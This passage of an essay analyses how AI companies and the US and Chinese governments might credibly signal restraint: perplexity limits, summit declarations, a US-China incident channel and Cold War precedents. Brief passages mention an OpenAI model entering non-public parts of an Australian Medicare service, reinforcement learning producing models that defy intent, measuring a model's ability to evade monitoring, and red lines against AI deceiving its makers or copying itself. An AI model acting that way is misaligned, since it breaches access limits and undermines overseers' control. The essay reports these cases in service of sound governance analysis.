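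They gave up almost nothing by writing this, and a company that expected the negotiations to fail could have written it too. The plan still improves on the chief executives' exchange in September, when none of them said what pace would be slow enough. Two companies that accept the same perplexity limit can at least check whether they have kept to it, provided perplexity measures what they think it does.

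Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubted that it would. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate. Mowshowitz had called on the company to do so a few days earlier. OpenAI and, 12 days later, Anthropic had each disclosed something they would normally keep secret. This resembles the small first step in Kydd's model of reassurance, although the stakes were far smaller than in a delayed training run.

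Kaplan's main objections concern what happens after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback on the results. Perplexity measures none of the progress made in this stage. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the figures he used, which are scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability.

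| OpenAI models | Loss after pretraining | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

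His other objection was that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing how they train so that the loss gets worse but the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z can be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any text with a Z in it, so its perplexity is infinite. A trick that would be harder to spot is to train a model with a perplexity of 4 to give a probability of one in a million to a few words that make up 1 percent of the text. Its perplexity rises to about 4.5, although it predicts everything else as well as before.

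A company could use such a trick to train a model beyond the limit and report a number within it. To catch this, Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read each company's training algorithms and data and try to bring out any hidden abilities. Some cases would still be unclear, such as when a company trains its model to predict several words at once for good technical reasons. They note that Pachocki did not say who would settle such disputes.

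They nevertheless support a limit, because they expect outsiders to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or they broke it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the leading ones, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most about halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if the cap leads companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

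Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder for a rival to check. METR had just spent weeks studying the third with access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Its researchers and Anthropic's were still unsure how to interpret much of what they saw, and competitors could not see most of it.

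## Government declarations and signals between the United States and China

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a limit and could check each other's compliance, they could not hold a Chinese developer to it. Only governments could do that, and the American and Chinese governments would each first want to know whether the other feared AI enough to restrain its own companies. Since 2023, governments have declared their views at a series of AI summits, and the United States and China have made a few promises directly to each other.

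### Four summits

| Summit | What the signatories said about catastrophic risk | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI could pose severe risks, for example by evading human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | China |
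| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific | About 60 governments, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing specific | More than 80 governments, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power |

UKTN's *World leaders sign the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes how the British technology secretary announced the joint declaration to leaders, executives and academics at Bletchley Park. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Before the summit, an American official might have suspected that Beijing shared this concern. Afterwards, each government had approved the same sentence and seen the other approve it, which made their concern close to common knowledge. But approving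 the sentence was not a costly signal, and neither government had said what it would do about the risk.

In Seoul, some governments were more precise. Ten countries and the EU signed a short leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers wrote that severe risks could come from AI that deceives people or copies itself without permission, and they agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. China took part in the talks but did not sign this more informative statement, although its signature was the one Washington would most have wanted to see.

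At the Paris summit, the new American vice-president, JD Vance, told world leaders that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement. Until that week, other governments could have hoped that the Trump administration would continue the work begun at Bletchley. Now they all knew that the administration disagreed, and each knew that the others had heard Vance too. A public refusal can damage a joint effort more than private doubts can, because each remaining member also has to expect the others to lose confidence.

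Refusing to sign a statement does not by itself show what a government objects to. Observers could tell the American and British refusals to sign the Paris statement apart only because both governments gave reasons. Vance objected mainly to regulation that might hold back the industry. Britain refused partly for the opposite reason, complaining that the statement did not deal adequately with national security or explain how global governance would work in practice. The statement made no claim about catastrophe that either government could have rejected.

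The United States signed again a year later in New Delhi, but the declaration was mostly about access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, making clear that the signature did not reflect a change of position. Bletchley is still the only one of the four summits at which the United States and China both signed a sentence about catastrophic harm, and the United States did so under a different administration.

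### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published the point about nuclear weapons, so neither could later deny having agreed to it.

Biden and Xi gave up almost nothing by promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required a human in the loop for such decisions, and Biden had only two months left in office. A government that secretly planned to automate its missiles could have made the same promise. The promise is still fairly believable, because hardly any leader would want to let a machine make that decision, so neither man had much reason to lie. The two governments have much more to gain from lying about whether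 they will slow down AI.

Neither side can verify the promise, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Biden and Xi also spoke only of the decision to use the weapons, not of the warning systems that leaders rely on to know whether an attack has begun. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's false alarm would still be making the decision, but would have little freedom in making it.

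### The incident channel of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal, which made it easier for Beijing to accept. Xi began a state visit to Washington three days later, and by its end the two governments had agreed to set up a channel.

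The two governments announced the agreement in slightly different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel "for SI incidents", while Beijing referred to an AI dialogue and AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the agreement seventh of eight.

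Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text does not use it. If "super intelligence" just means artificial intelligence, the difference hardly matters. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and almost no incident so far would count under that definition.

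When Trump visited Beijing in May, both governments said they had agreed on "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The two governments therefore have common knowledge of the words they approved, but not of a plan.

Agreeing to the channel required little of either government. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave few details, although some analysts thought such working-level contacts could stop problems from escalating. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report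 or what should happen after an alert. As of 17 November, they had not announced a date for that month's talks either.

The same article mentions that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did this to a Chinese government service, Beijing might want to hear about it within hours, while Washington might consider it below the threshold for reporting. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

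A working channel would make warnings more reassuring, but it would also make silence more alarming. Suppose China detects an intrusion by an American AI system and thinks it 20 percent likely to be a deliberate attack. Suppose also that Washington would send a prompt warning after 70 percent of accidents and would falsely report an accident in 10 percent of attacks. If a warning arrives, China's estimate of the chance of an attack should fall to about 3 percent. If none arrives, it should rise to about 43 percent. Without a channel, China would have no reason to expect a warning, so its estimate would stay at 20 percent. A channel that one side neglects could therefore be more dangerous than no channel.

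A channel for reporting AI incidents could go unused. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. Each government can check whether the other answers a call, but not whether it is hiding an incident of its own. The first honest alert would be a better signal than the agreement to set up the channel, because it would embarrass the government that sent it and might reveal what its models can do. A government that only wanted to appear responsible would be tempted to keep quiet.

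Later signals were mixed. On 10 November Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary had mentioned neither topic. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

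CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes how new American restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations. The restrictions are weak evidence that Washington wants to win the race rather than slow it, because an American government that wanted to slow down safely would also want a longer lead. Beijing could still interpret them as a sign that Washington wants to win.

### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

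The public record shows concern in Beijing about losing control of AI, although some Americans assume there is none. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world had to stop AI from becoming a runaway horse. At the same meeting Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people.

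In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed a joint statement on "red lines" for AI. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, as well as Bengio and Hinton. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power by improper means, help people make weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers.

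In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework whose list of future dangers included AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that a driver can't safely accelerate unless the brakes work.

Speeches to foreigners are weak evidence of what a government will do, especially when the country is behind in the AI race, as China has been. The standards committee's framework is stronger evidence because its main readers are Chinese companies and regulators, whom Beijing had no reason to frighten for the sake of appearances. The scientists' statements show that a Chinese professor can speak publicly about extinction, but not how much influence such professors have. None of these people said China would slow down if the United States did.

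### Gorbachev's troop cuts

The Cold War offers an example of a government that acted as well as talked. On 7 December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years, and he asked for nothing in return. He would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Altogether he would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from the European part of the Soviet Union and from its allies' territory.

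The type of forces Gorbachev chose to give up mattered as much as the number. NATO's main fear was a surprise attack across Germany, and he promised to withdraw the assault and river-crossing units that such an attack would need. A Soviet leader would need these units to invade but not to defend his country. The cuts would therefore set back an aggressive leader more than a peaceful one, as a credible signal must in Spence's and Kydd's models.

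Western governments could also check the Soviet withdrawal by using satellites to count tanks, and in April 1989 foreign reporters watched the first tanks leave Hungary by train. American inspectors were already visiting Soviet missile bases under a treaty signed in 1987.

Even so, many people in Washington remained doubtful. Brent Scowcroft, the new president's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and he suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance. The cuts also saved money that Gorbachev badly needed because the Soviet economy was in trouble, and they would still leave the Soviet bloc with more tanks than NATO. Doubts faded as the troops left, and above all when Gorbachev let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall later that year without sending in the army.

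Doing the same with AI would be harder, for three reasons. First, satellites can find a large data centre and perhaps estimate its power use, but they can't see whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Progress also comes from better algorithms, which a small group of researchers can develop without anything visible from outside. Second, a government that disbands a tank division needs months to rebuild it, whereas a company can restore a deleted model from a hidden copy in an afternoon. Third, AI has few equivalents of the river-crossing units. The skills that let a model find and repair flaws in software also let it attack other people's software, so a country can't easily give up its means of attack and keep its defences.

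Computer chips are the closest equivalent in AI to tanks, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and inspectors could count them. If a country shut down a large share of its chips under inspection, a rival could see the sacrifice, though the country could offset part of the loss with better algorithms.

### Restraint from a position of strength

Gorbachev was reassuring rivals who were about as strong as the Soviet Union. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage", making it so much stronger than all of them that it could get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but fear of it might lead a government to start a preventive war, or to develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

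Restraint here means that the United States would not use such power to threaten another country's survival. The United States could keep this promise and still race to build the AI, but a rival that felt safe from domination would have one less reason to race.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that deters a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country vastly richer and stronger. The other, the type shift problem, is that a government may be sincere now, but voters can replace it, and great power can change the people who hold it.

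A simplified version of their model shows why sacrifices made in advance don't help. Suppose the United States and China would each lose 3 from a preventive war, and China would lose 8 from American domination. An aggressive American government would gain 10 from domination, and a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained government would give up as much as 3 to convince China and avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 13, because it would avoid the war and then dominate. An aggressive government would therefore copy any sacrifice that a restrained one was willing to make.

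A large enough penalty for breaking the promise could work. An aggressive government would still gain 6 by dominating if the penalty were 4, but it would lose 2 if the penalty were 12, so it would keep its word. A penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be too weak to impose the penalty themselves.

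Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. The last three in the table are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

| Option | How it would work | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Officials keep repeating assurances and learn whether rivals believe them | Private assurances are cheap talk |
| Rules for AI models | Developers train models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Users can often get round such training, and rivals can't easily verify it |
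| Checks on the president | Congress gets a say before any first strike, including a covert one | A brief attack by machines might escape the legal definitions |
| Escrow | America keeps many of its chips in a country it doesn't control, uses them remotely and loses them if it attacks | It might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Either side might fool the sensors, or America might keep other weapons |
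| Automatic degradation | An American first strike shuts down key American assets, such as military data centres | A false alarm could do the same |

Some of these signals could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons might reassure a rival about how America would use them, but might also convince it that such weapons were coming.

Reassuring a rival is hardest when it is certain that America will gain overwhelming power, because the risk of domination then depends entirely on American intentions. It is easier when the rival is unsure. In the example, China would attack only if it thought domination more than 37.5 percent likely, since 37.5 percent of 8 is 3. Suppose China thinks an American government with overwhelming power would be 60 percent likely to use it to dominate China. If America is certain to gain that power, reassurance has to lower the 60 percent to below 37.5. But if China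 sees a 90 percent chance that such power is possible and, if it is, an 80 percent chance that America gets it, the risk of domination is 43 percent, and China attacks unless it is reassured. Lowering the 60 percent to 50 would reduce the risk to 36 percent, which is enough to prevent the war.

Patell and Guest add that the promise may not need to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up within ten years needs to feel safe only until then. This makes modest measures more useful than they would be against a rival that expects the worst, though nobody has measured how afraid Chinese leaders are.

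### Weakness and small steps

Critics of such measures think that an adversary would see restraint as weakness and exploit it. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting in its own interest, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging. They point out that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. This explains why restraint need not be a favour to the adversary, but it doesn't show that the adversary wouldn't exploit it. Patell and Guest acknowledge a version of this risk, since rivals may press the United States to make further promises that it ought to refuse once it has a reliable way to bind itself.

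Supporters of reassurance reply, more practically, that governments can take steps that are small, easy to reverse and easy to check. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Other countries could detect such tests from far away, and Kennedy could resume them if another country tested. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests.

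An earlier attempt had gone worse. The three countries had stopped all nuclear tests in late 1958, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began a large series that it must have prepared during the pause. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. It had lost some time, but it remained secure because it noticed the Soviet tests at once and could respond quickly.

The same qualities make small steps less convincing because, as in Kydd's model, an insincere government would lose little by copying them. Governments would therefore have to raise the stakes gradually, and only as fast as they could check on each other, which could be slow with AI. If inspectors could detect secret training within a month, a country that had stopped in good faith would fall at most about a month behind before it could resume. If detection took a year, it could fall a year behind, which is more than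 most estimates of the American lead over China.
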